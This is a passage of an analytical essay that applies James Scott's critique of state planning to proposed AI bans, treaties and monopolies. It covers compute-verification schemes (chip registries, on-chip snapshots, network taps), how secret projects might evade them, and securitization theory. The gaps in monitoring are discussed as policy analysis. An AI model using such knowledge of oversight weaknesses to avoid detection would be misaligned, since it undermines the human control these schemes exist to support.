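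As with the peanut scheme in Tanganyika, the planners' ignorance was enough to cause the failure. But people can abandon a bad plan more easily when they aren't coerced. In the Andes, breeders designed an ideal potato and expected farmers to remake their fields to suit it. The new potatoes usually failed within three or four years. But most farmers had never relied on the breeders' instructions. They planted some of the new potatoes where they seemed useful, often among their own varieties, and could drop them when yields fell. Many Tanzanian villagers also drifted back to better land, but they had to defy the government to do so.

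### Getting rid of mosquitoes

The foresters and breeders needed their trees and crops to keep growing, but somebody who bans AI would have no such need. If the foresters had only wanted to cut the forest down, their ignorance of soil fungi would not have mattered.

Scott does describe one campaign that aimed only to get rid of something. Between 1947 and 1960, governments and farmers around the world used huge quantities of pesticides, including DDT against mosquitoes. Researchers had worked out what dose would kill the insects. By that measure the campaign succeeded, and malaria became much less common. But DDT residues also passed up the food chain, and birds laid eggs with fragile shells. The people who designed the spraying had not been watching the birds. Members of the public raised the alarm when they noticed fewer songbirds outside their windows. Scientists then traced the cause,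 and legislators banned DDT.

This is probably the best comparison in the book for a plan that would only stop or destroy AI. It suggests that such a plan can work even if the planners have only a simplified description of their target, so Scott's account of why plans fail gives little reason to expect this kind to fail. But the planners may still do serious damage to things they never thought to describe. "Burn all GPUs" is the extreme case, because the team would know what the chips were but hardly anything about who depended on them.

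The DDT case also shows why it matters who can complain. Bird lovers could write to newspapers and vote, and officials could stop the spraying. A secret team that destroyed the world's chips in one operation would hear about the side effects only after it had finished.

### When a technology becomes a way of working

How much damage a ban would do depends on whether its target is still mostly a piece of technology or has become part of what people do. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which argues that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, distinguishes new methods, such as large language models, from the products companies build with them and from people's adoption of those products. New methods can spread quickly, but adoption takes much longer because people and organizations have to change how they work.

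Electricity is its main example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly affected productivity. The gains came when factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines and gave workers more autonomy. A government order to stop making dynamos would have inconvenienced a few factories in the early years. Later, the same order would have interfered with how most industrial workers did their jobs, although it would still have described only a machine.

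According to a study the essay cites, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These figures suggest that AI was widely familiar by then but that few jobs yet depended on it. Both figures are more than two years old and probably too low by now. If AI follows the path of electricity, a halt will become more disruptive every year, which gives supporters of a ban a reason to want one soon.

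Stopping new models, however, is very different from withdrawing existing ones. A cap on training would let people keep the tools they already had. When Anthropic disabled two of its models in June 2026 after the government's order, all their users lost access at once, including people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

The essay opposes drastic measures of either kind. It argues that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from using it, and that measures based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. If this is right, a ban on a few large training runs targets the wrong thing, however well it works. But this holds only if nothing terrible can happen before a company puts a model to use, and supporters of a ban mostly fear a system that escapes its developers' control. Scott's argument cannot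 settle this disagreement, which is about what advanced AI will be able to do.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments have tried broadly banning a technology without taking over the industry around it. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The convention forbids developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, retaining, transferring or using chemical weapons, according to Israel National News. Members also had to destroy any stocks they held.

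The ban is broad, but it interferes with chemistry as little as possible. Many dangerous chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so companies may still make them for peaceful purposes. Governments must declare plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts, and international inspectors visit some of these plants to check the declarations. The inspectors do not tell companies how to make their products or whom to sell them to.

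Destroying the declared stocks took until July 2023, when workers in Kentucky processed the last rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants throughout, watching through cameras and checking records. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), verified the destruction of 72,304 metric tonnes. Eight countries had declared these stocks, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention.

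Even so, the total covers only weapons that governments declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid airstrikes after a chemical attack near Damascus, and declared weapons at 26 sites. Inspectors later suspected about 100 more sites, and found evidence that the government had used chemical weapons repeatedly in the civil war. Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria in May 2026.

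Britain also accuses Russia of serious violations. In November 2026 it told the other members that Russian operatives had used a Novichok nerve agent on British soil in 2018 and that Russian forces were using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Russia denies breaking the treaty. The second charge shows how hard it is to ban a chemical without also judging how it is used. The Convention lets police use tear gas against rioters but forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare, so an inspector who finds a canister has to find out what it was for.

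The Chemical Weapons Convention has not caused anything like one of Scott's disasters. Farmers still have fertilizer, and no country has had to reorganize its chemical industry around a central plan. The treaty's failures happened because governments cheated. This record is more encouraging for people who worry about the side effects of an AI ban than for people who worry about AI itself. A ban on chemical weapons can be worth having even if a few countries break it. But Yudkowsky thinks a single secret AI project could kill everyone, so a similar rate of cheating would make an AI treaty worthless to him.

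The comparison also favors AI bans because hardly anybody outside an army wants sarin, and an inspector can treat a sarin-filled rocket as a weapon. A model that can design a new weapon might also be the best tool for designing medicines. A compute limit would block both uses, because a count of operations doesn't show what a model is for.

### Who has to keep cooperating

Syria shows how much a ban depends on the people it restrains. From 2014 the inspectors could not confirm that Assad's declaration of chemical weapons was complete. They suspected for years that something was missing, but they needed Syrians to show them where it was. UN News' *Syria* reports that after Assad fell in December 2024, the new government opened sites to the inspectors and gave them more than 60,000 pages of documents, which made the discoveries of 2026 possible. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical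 stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the Syrians destroyed 42 aerial bombs that August, the first such destruction since 2014.

Even work that everybody says they want can drag on for decades. Japan still has not finished destroying the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China in the Second World War. The Chinese delegation says Japan has missed four deadlines, according to *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

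An AI ban would therefore still have the problem Scott describes, but the problem would fall on fewer people. Chip makers, data-center engineers and a few dozen governments would have to keep telling inspectors the truth. That is a much smaller demand than asking 13 million villagers to live and farm as instructed. The demand would grow if the ban had to cover smaller computers, or if governments had to tighten it as algorithms improved.

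### Seeds that farmers cannot save

A body that built and distributed AI would be in a very different position, and Scott's agriculture chapter shows why. Farmers used to save some of each year's corn to sow the next. Hybrid corn yields well, but its seed does not breed true, so farmers who switch to it have to buy new seed every year. An apparently technical improvement moved a decision from millions of farms to a few companies, without anyone needing to pass a law against saving seed.

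People who use AI through a company's servers are much like farmers who plant hybrid corn. They can use the model only as long as the owner lets them, and on the owner's terms. An open-weight model is more like the older seed, since anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it and adapt it to local needs. A monopoly that allowed only its own models would remove the open-weight option for the most capable AI. It would then decide what tools people everywhere could work with, even if its charter covered only safety and computing power.

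It would also have to make those tools work in places its staff had never seen. The Knight essay describes a commercial tool for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection. A hospital can drop such a tool and try another supplier's, but if the only supplier is an international consortium, the hospital has to persuade the consortium to fix it.

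### How much of the critique survives

The table applies these distinctions to the plans, and its last column extends Scott's argument to AI.

| Plan | What it acts on | Forbid or build | Whose cooperation it needs | How much of the critique survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban on a few large facilities | Mostly things: chips and buildings | Forbid | Governments, chip makers and data-center staff | Least: a thin description may be enough, though officials can still miss side effects |
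| Burning the world's chips | Things, but also all the work that depends on them | Forbid | Almost nobody's, if the team's AI is powerful enough | Little about missing the target, a great deal about unintended damage |
| MIRI's agreement | Chips and training runs worldwide, perhaps for decades | Forbid, until members decide to resume | Many governments, for a long time | Some: more as the ban reaches smaller computers |
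| Plan A | Chips at first, then the pace of companies' work | Both | The United States, China and the companies | A good deal, because the two governments must manage development as well as limit it |
| National project | Research, which is a practice | Build | Researchers, contractors and allies | Much, though competing foreign projects may expose its mistakes |
| MAGIC or Intelsat for AGI | Research, and everybody's access to the results | Both | Members, outsiders and all the people who use the AI | Most: the project has to build something that works for people it does not know |

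The table ranks plans only by how much the planners would need to know about other people's circumstances for the plan to work, so a lower-ranked plan is not necessarily worse. MAGIC might prevent a catastrophe that a narrow ban would not, and a ban that hardly affects ordinary life may be too weak to stop a determined government.

The narrow ban keeps its advantage only while dangerous AI needs large, conspicuous facilities. If a small group could train such a system on scattered, ordinary computers, officials could no longer enforce the ban by watching a few buildings. The ban would then target a practice, and officials would have to find out what a great many people were doing with their computers.

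## Detecting rival AI projects worldwide

A consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI has to find unauthorized projects, and so do the members of a treaty that bans advanced AI. The number of computers officials would have to watch depends on what they are looking for and how cheaply people can build it. Researchers have studied this problem in some detail since 2023, mostly on behalf of governments that might one day want to check each other's promises.

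### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed the scheme that later proposals develop. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) He started from the difficulty that training a useful model and training a criminal one look the same from outside, because they need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. His solution has five steps:

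1. At random moments, each chip pauses and copies the part of the model it is holding in memory. It stores a hash of the copy, a short code that works like a fingerprint.
2. The chip's owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints. The owner has to produce the training record behind each one.
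4. On an isolated computer that both sides trust, they repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the record is genuine. The inspectors never see the raw data.
5. Governments keep a directory of who owns every chip, so that the inspectors' sample covers all of them.

Inspectors only need to catch one chip from each forbidden run, which keeps the numbers manageable. Suppose they want a 90 percent chance of detecting a run within 30 days of its end, and each chip takes a snapshot about every ten days. For runs that use a small part of the world's chips, Shavit's formula then comes to roughly this:

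chips to inspect each year ≈ 2.4 × (operations that all the world's chips could perform in a year) ÷ (operations in the forbidden run)

Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time. Catching a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections each, that is 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. (Strictly, the guarantee covers runs that go on to twice the limit.)

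He presents this as a design with unsolved problems. Nobody has a secure way to prove that a training record is genuine. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and inspectors have no simple way to tell it from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that owners agreed to have monitored.

### Factories

Chip factories are the easiest place to look. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make the chips needed for efficient AI training. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Shavit suggests filming the key machines continuously, and tracking the equipment that prints chips so that no country could open a new plant unnoticed. Each batch would have a recorded holder at every stage, and the last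 holder would be accountable for any missing chips.

This exposes a few very large companies, which already count their output carefully. But it comes too late for the chips they have already sold. Hundreds of thousands of these already existed in 2023, many without the security features Shavit's proposal needs. Governments might not be able to find them all.

### The chip registry

A registry would track chips after they leave the factory. Marsh describes it as a database of all AI chips above a certain speed, with their owners and locations. He thinks the United States could start one alone, using the Defense Production Act to demand information at home and its intelligence agencies to gather it abroad. He wants it to begin soon, because the number of chips keeps growing and China is learning to make its own.

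Chips could also report where they are. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that owners could use these reports to show that their chips had not gone to a forbidden buyer, which could spare them some paperwork. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wants location checks to stop smuggling, with or without a treaty. Each chip signs its reports with a secret key, so the reports can be trusted only if that key stays secret.

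Plan A would move chips as well as list them. According to Astral Codex Ten, it expects the United States and China to track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and the two governments would use chipmakers' customer records to find the others. They would then move the chips to licensed "whitesites" that both could inspect. Nyerere's officials put villages along main roads for much the same reason, although chips, unlike farmers, can work equally well after being moved.

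The missing 1.5 percent of chips could be enough to exceed proposed limits on AI training. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s when the world has about 200 million. At the speed Shavit gives for an H100, the project could perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations in a year, which is 16 times the limit in Forethought's treaty and 16,000 times the limit proposed for MAGIC. Real training runs achieve only a fraction of the rated speed, but the total would still be far over both limits.

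The Plan A team can tolerate this because companies that obey the rules would keep improving their own models, with vastly more chips. The team calculates that a secret project would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Replying to a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one member put the chance that such a project would match top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10 percent, and the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly weaken by then at about 50 percent. These estimates are rough, and in *Additional research for Plan A* the team reports that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

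The same hidden chips would matter much more under a ban, since no lawful project would be ahead of the one using them. A ban therefore needs to detect smaller amounts of computing power. MIRI's agreement forbids training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitors those above 10<sup>22</sup>. It also requires owners to put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. At full rated speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the cluster limit helps to enforce the training limit. The agreement leaves the definition of an AI chip largely to a technical body. One of the drafters expects it to cover some of the desktop processors Nvidia sells for AI work.

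### Data centers and electricity

The largest data centers are hard to hide because of their size and the heat they give off. Marsh thinks American intelligence agencies could find a high proportion of the world's computing power without any other country's help. Monitoring from outside is also the least intrusive method, because analysts can study satellite images and electricity supplies without entering a building or asking anyone to fill in a form.

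However, the method depends on size. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations spread over a year would take about 3,200 H100s at full speed and a few megawatts of power. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> would take a tenth of that, which is no more than some ordinary commercial buildings use. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so investigators can't assume that a big project needs one big building. Verification researchers therefore tend to favor tracking the chips, with the search for secret data centers as a backup.

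### What the chips are doing

A government could know where every chip is and still not know whether the owners are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible. They remained hopeful because inspectors with enough access, for instance to the inside of a data center, can often do without these solutions. Some of the tools a treaty would need most, including on-chip meters and cryptographic proofs of training, are still among the least mature.

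Newer designs try to rely less on the chips. In MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, devices on the network cables record the data passing between machines. Operators commit to these records in advance, and inspectors check random samples in isolated facilities, in some cases by rerunning the computation. The system could confirm that a data center was only using approved models and not training new ones.

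Plan A's supporters want data centers to switch to an "inference-only" mode, in which they only run finished models, so that companies could keep earning money during a pause. Marsh estimates that converting the data centers would take an agency with a few thousand vetted installers and auditors. Some of the parts do not work well yet. One proposal is to wipe the memory of each rack of chips regularly so that secret training can't build up there. In an early test, a wipe took about 24 hours and missed more than 100 terabytes.

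Because any one method may fail, researchers have also proposed six largely independent layers of verification. One uses functions built into the chips, two use outside devices such as network taps and sensors that measure power use, and the other three depend on people. If fully developed, each layer could verify compliance by itself, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

These checks affect many more people than a factory inspection does, because the network traffic contains users' questions and the answers to them. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a claim without revealing the data behind it, could in principle protect this information. In one informal experiment, such a proof took over a million times as much computing as the work it checked, though inspectors might make this practical by sampling very few cases. A member of the Plan A team has acknowledged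 that leaks of sensitive information are still an unsolved problem.

Shavit's scheme would also affect small developers. The owner of a sampled chip would have to document every training run on it, however small, because inspectors cannot tell from a fragment of a model how large the run was. A university laboratory that used data-center chips for a harmless project would have to keep records that inspectors could check.

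Even perfect monitoring of training would miss models that already exist. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) focuses on unauthorized development and leaves unauthorized use to future research. Some uses may remain unmonitored for political reasons. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe difficulties with any detailed regulation of mobile devices that contain AI, such as weapons, because governments will not want foreigners examining them.

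### The people who know how

A large secret project needs many specialists, any of whom might reveal it, so the United Nations brief includes protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowing also draws on what Scott calls metis, the practical knowledge people gain from experience. An engineer may notice that a computing job labeled as weather modeling behaves strangely, or that several colleagues have moved to a company nobody has heard of, even if neither sign is on an official checklist.

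Whistleblowers are least reliable when a government runs the secret project itself, which is also when a treaty would most depend on them. The government controls the police, so an engineer who reports the project may be risking her life. An offer of asylum would help only if she and her family could leave.

An agency that did not trust people to come forward could monitor them. MIRI's agreement would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs, and inspectors could not detect that research by counting chips. They would have to find out what researchers were working on through interviews, visits or employment records. MAGIC's "lifestyle monitoring" would apply to scientists who had chosen to join the consortium. Similar monitoring of everybody with the relevant skills would make expertise a reason for suspicion, and it would still miss a mathematician who had never worked on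 AI.

### A widening net

Any fixed compute limit catches less each year as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* every year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 ÷ ln *r* years. At a factor of 3, an ability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will need 10<sup>25</sup> after about 2.1 years. At a factor of 6, the same drop takes about 1.3 years.

The true rate is quite uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. At those rates, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 1.8 to 5.3 each year. The table uses 1.8 as the slow case. Its inspector numbers are based on Shavit's assumptions, with the world's stock of chips held at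 10 million.

| Compute needed | H100s for a one-year run at full speed | Inspectors | Years to get there at 1.8× a year | At 3× | At 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 3,200 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 320 | 230 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 32 | 2,300 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 3 | 23,000 | 11.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

In four years, then, inspectors might need to look for runs ten times smaller than today's, which would mean watching more companies, or a thousand times smaller, which would mean watching individual machines. The number of sites would grow, though how much would depend on how owners had spread their chips. The workload also grows with the stock of chips. With the 200 million H100-equivalents that Plan A expects in 2029, catching runs of 10<sup>25</sup> would take about 1,500 inspectors instead of 230.

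The trend may not continue at any of these rates. Some improvements help large runs more than small ones, and a treaty that restricted research would slow progress. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, which could help a secret project keep up, so the plan favors progress from more chips over progress from better methods.

Shavit suggests, more hopefully, that society may mainly need to worry about the newest and largest systems. If people can adapt to each level of ability before it becomes cheap, the limit can rise with the technology and inspectors can keep watching only the biggest runs. But if some fixed level of ability would let anyone kill everyone, as Yudkowsky believes, inspectors will have to watch smaller and smaller runs until somebody solves alignment.

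### The dispute over home computers

Plan A, published in July 2026, started an argument about whether chip regulation leads to a surveillance state. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replied that the plan mostly means inspections and paperwork for a few powerful firms. Factories, buyers and data centers would have to register, and buyers would need permission to resell. Companies that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed. The chips would eventually carry software that either government could use to stop them.

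Alexander compares this to American rules on addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies that handle Xanax must register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs only $14. He concedes that the rules cause doctors and patients a lot of trouble, including missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. He also says that the Trump administration introduced comparable chip rules in January 2026, including checks on chipmakers' customers and those customers' customers. He says hardly anyone called these rules dystopian.

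Plan A would exempt ordinary computers at first, because it estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. But if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, the plan would cap and tax production, or have manufacturers redesign their chips so that they could not train AI. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

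This exception worried many of his readers. One, who had built his desktop computer from old server parts, pointed out that chips that are expensive today will become cheap. He did not want a lock on his own machine that restricted what it could calculate. Others doubted that the redesign was possible, because graphics and AI rely on similar arithmetic. They expected manufacturers to make chips that fell just below any legal limit, and regulators to respond by lowering the limit.

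A defender of the plan answered that the law often draws arbitrary lines. American food regulators, for example, object to an average of four rodent hairs per 100 grams of apple butter but accept three. Another reader pointed out that customers don't pay more for apple butter with more rodent hairs, whereas chipmakers earn more by getting as close to the limit as they can. This seems right. A limit could still be useful, but regulators would have to keep revising it.

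Alexander is right about the rules Plan A would start with, but his critics are right about where those rules could lead. Alexander's introduction to the plan on Astral Codex Ten says that once people can train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, deals that do not rely on trust become impossible, and stopping such training entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Plan A is supposed to finish before then, so the two sides mostly disagree about whether it would finish in time and whether governments would give up their powers afterwards. Alexander himself worries that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as the ban on new open-weight models, and leave out the parts that spread it.

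### Why chips are not like uranium

Shavit modeled his system on nuclear inspections, in which a single agency checks that countries use uranium for electricity and not for bombs. David Schneider-Joseph, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, argues that the comparison fails. In large quantities, uranium has only those two main uses. The general-purpose technology is the electricity, so inspectors can monitor the uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips are themselves general-purpose, so controlling them closely intrudes on everyone who computes with them.

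Schneider-Joseph played a leading part in advising the US government on chip export controls, and he still thinks some of these controls and some checks on customers are justified. He spent months looking for a technical method that would identify only the excessively risky uses and leave everyone else's privacy intact, but concluded that there probably isn't one.

His argument is strongest against plans that would judge what people use AI for. A limit on the size of training runs is easier to inspect, since inspectors need to measure a run but not judge its purpose. But even this inspection is hard to keep narrow. Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors need records of small runs to rule out large ones. Newer work on network taps and zero-knowledge proofs may eventually prove Schneider-Joseph wrong. Until it does, a government that wanted strict control soon would have to intrude on people's privacy.

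He also thinks that whoever controlled the world's computing power could use it to make an authoritarian society permanent, especially when democracies are already weakening. He thinks this danger is probably greater than the one the controls are meant to prevent. He doesn't estimate either, and somebody who shares Yudkowsky's expectation of extinction would consider extinction the greater danger. But he is right that slowing AI down has its own risks, which depend on the method.

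### Watching everybody

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) presents an extreme case for detection. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if anyone had been able to build one from common materials. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has become much better at preventive policing of individuals and at global governance.

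To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send a continuous encrypted recording to computers that analyze what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches the recording and can question the wearer, send an inspector or call the police. He estimates that if this cost $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 percent of global income. (At market exchange rates it would have been slightly more than 1 percent in 2019.) He thinks it might save money by reducing ordinary crime.

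Bostrom offers the tag as a thought experiment and acknowledges that such a system could help tyrants. His estimate leaves out what people would lose under it. Even honest officers would have to deal with mistakes. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, they would have to clear about eight million innocent people while knowing little about what was normal in each person's work or home.

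None of the verification proposals above calls for surveillance this invasive. Shavit rejects the surveillance of personal computers as "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". But an AI that could kill everyone and that anyone could train at home would be one of Bostrom's black balls, and finding every rival would then require searching homes.

### Which layers resemble Scott's cases

On the four-feature scale, recording what is already there counts as partial legibility, and forced rearrangement counts as strong.

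| What officials watch | Imposed legibility |
|---|---|
| Chip factories | Partial: inspectors record the output of a few plants that already count it |
| Chip owners and locations | Partial while the registry is only a list; strong if owners must move their chips to licensed sites |
| Data centers, from outside | Partial: analysts record what they can see and change nothing |
| The work chips do | Strong: operators must alter their systems and keep records so that inspectors can check them |
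| Researchers | Partial if they come forward voluntarily; strong if an agency tracks them |
| Home computers | Strong: manufacturers must limit what owners can do with their own machines |
| Everybody, by freedom tag | Strong: people may not leave the record even for an hour |

The measures in the first three rows mostly resemble ordinary regulation, and even the forced relocation of chips would fall on companies with lawyers and lobbyists. The people in the last three rows are much more like Scott's villagers, because they would have to change how they work or live so that officials could see them.

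A plan can also need rows further down the table the longer it lasts. Plan A could rely mainly on the first four rows if it really ended within a decade or two. MIRI's agreement might have to last for several decades, and as training became cheaper, its inspectors would need to know more about researchers and small computers. Its designers would have to say in advance which rows they were willing to use, and what they would do if those were not enough.

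## How the claim of an emergency makes sweeping plans possible

Few people would normally let officials decide what their home computers may run, so the more intrusive AI plans depend on persuading people that there is an emergency.

Scott writes that authoritarian states have usually developed most easily during war, revolution, depression and struggles for national liberation. Leaders can seize emergency powers at such times, and the previous government has often lost its legitimacy. New elites who want to break with the past come forward. The groups that might have resisted them are weak, and everyone else is readier to accept a new order. He places the peak of high modernism in the First World War, when the warring states, Germany above all, mobilized their whole economies. Late colonial governments, however, could sometimes override popular opposition without an emergency.

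People were already living through the emergencies Scott describes. The AI emergency is mostly a prediction, so anyone who wants special powers to deal with it has to convince people of something they cannot yet see.

### From a claim to a power

Political scientists have a theory of how this persuasion works, which they call securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the "Copenhagen School" of security studies, gave the standard account in 1998. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains it, there are three steps:

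1. A speaker presents an issue as an immediate threat to the existence of something, which the theory calls the referent object. This is often a state, but it can be a culture or the whole human species.
2. The audience whose support the speaker needs accepts the claim.
3. Their acceptance makes emergency measures legitimate, including some that the normal rules of politics would forbid.

*Against Aschenbrenner* uses a comparison to show how much the response to a threat depends on the way people classify it. Suppose one country builds a coal plant near its border, and the smoke kills ten people a year in the country next door. Nobody would expect the neighbor to bomb the plant. If the first country instead fired a missile that killed five people, the neighbor might consider bombing the launch site, although fewer people had died. Similarly, governments locked people in their homes over COVID-19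 but have let many other diseases spread without special measures.

The second step fails if the audience rejects the claim. The speaker has then made only a "securitizing move", according to E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, which places issues on a scale from non-politicized (nobody is publicly debating them) through politicized (they are on the agenda) to securitized (people regard them as existential threats). Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, drops the audience from the definition of securitization. She considers an issue securitized once the speaker, or somebody under the speaker's instructions, changes their behavior and the speaker justifies the change by pointing to the threat.

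Both versions explain how an audience comes to treat something as an emergency, whether or not it is one. An audience can also ignore a real emergency.

### Threats to a nation and threats to humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why governments so often ignore warnings about threats to humanity's survival. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) proposes a security policy to protect humankind as a whole. Sears thought that treating these threats as matters of national security could make them worse.

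Nathan Sears develops the argument in his dissertation, and the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints the abstract. No world authority can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the great powers have to agree that one exists. Their leaders hear two competing descriptions of the danger. One is that the technology threatens all of humanity, so governments should restrain themselves together. The other is that a rival threatens the nation, so the government should get the technology first. Sears found that leaders adopt the national description when they fear each other more than they fear the shared danger. He thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups influenced the government, and what the leaders believed.

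One of his three cases is the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, which ended with the Baruch Plan. The others are the Biological Weapons Convention and AI since 2014. *Against Aschenbrenner* describes a list of ten cases and counts the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes.

This evidence is suggestive, but it is hard to tell whether the theory explains failure or only describes it. Sears defines failure as a response too weak to remove the danger, and governments that decline to act together can nearly always give a national reason, so the rivalry may be another name for the failure. The success over ozone also has a simpler explanation, since industry had substitutes for the chemicals, and governments may talk about humanity most readily when they have little to give up.

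A later article adds the problem of timing to Sears's work. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, points out that when scientists invented the atomic bomb, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognized the threat, governments had organized their defenses around the bomb and would have found it hard to give up. Nuclear deterrence also seems unlikely to fail in any particular year, so each set of leaders can leave the problem to the next. The author thinks the same may happen with AI.

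If so, supporters of a plan that needs emergency powers will struggle to persuade anyone before a disaster. After one, they might get whatever they ask for, but it could be too late, and frightened people are unlikely to examine the details.

### How AI writers describe the emergency

Yudkowsky's writing follows the three steps closely, with humanity as the referent object. The title of his 2023 TIME article ends with the emergency measure, "We Need to Shut it All Down". The threat and the people under threat are both in the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

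The book compares AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark, in a passage that *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* quotes. Each rung brings a company five times as much money as the last, but the top one sets off an explosion that kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. If this is accurate, one company barely helps the world by stopping, because the others will keep climbing, and only somebody with authority over all the climbers can help. The comparison therefore includes both an emergency and a need for sweeping power to end it.

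Plans that put America first describe a different danger. *Against Aschenbrenner* counts 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and six of "humanity". This count is crude because "national security" is a stock phrase in Washington. His use of "existential" is more informative. Only one of the word's seven appearances clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to humanity, while three others concern an "existential race" with China.

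The two descriptions lead to different endgames. If AI itself is the enemy, governments have a reason to sign a treaty or set up a joint monopoly, whereas if China is the enemy, the United States has a reason to build superintelligence quickly, perhaps through a national project. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's forecast could help bring about the race it predicts, because a government that thinks it needs supremacy to survive will race even without a real competitor. This is a fair warning, but it does not show that he is wrong about China, since a forecast can also encourage a rivalry that already exists.

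O'Sullivan's Noema essay, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to both kinds of alarm. He notes that many of the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are building it. He argues that their warnings turn them into "reluctant guardians" whom society cannot do without, and who then need huge investments, little regulation and great authority. If extinction is at stake, he writes, public deliberation starts to look like a luxury. Each company can also justify hurrying by pointing to a less careful rival. People pay less attention to harms that AI already does, such as the constant monitoring of warehouse workers.

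O'Sullivan describes a real temptation, and the point about deliberation is close to Scott's account of emergencies. But O'Sullivan's argument fits company executives much better than Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the companies to stop. It also cannot show that the danger is imaginary, since people can profit from a true warning. Some of his proposals are close to those of Yudkowsky and Soares. He suggests that developers might have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research.

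### The warnings of 2026

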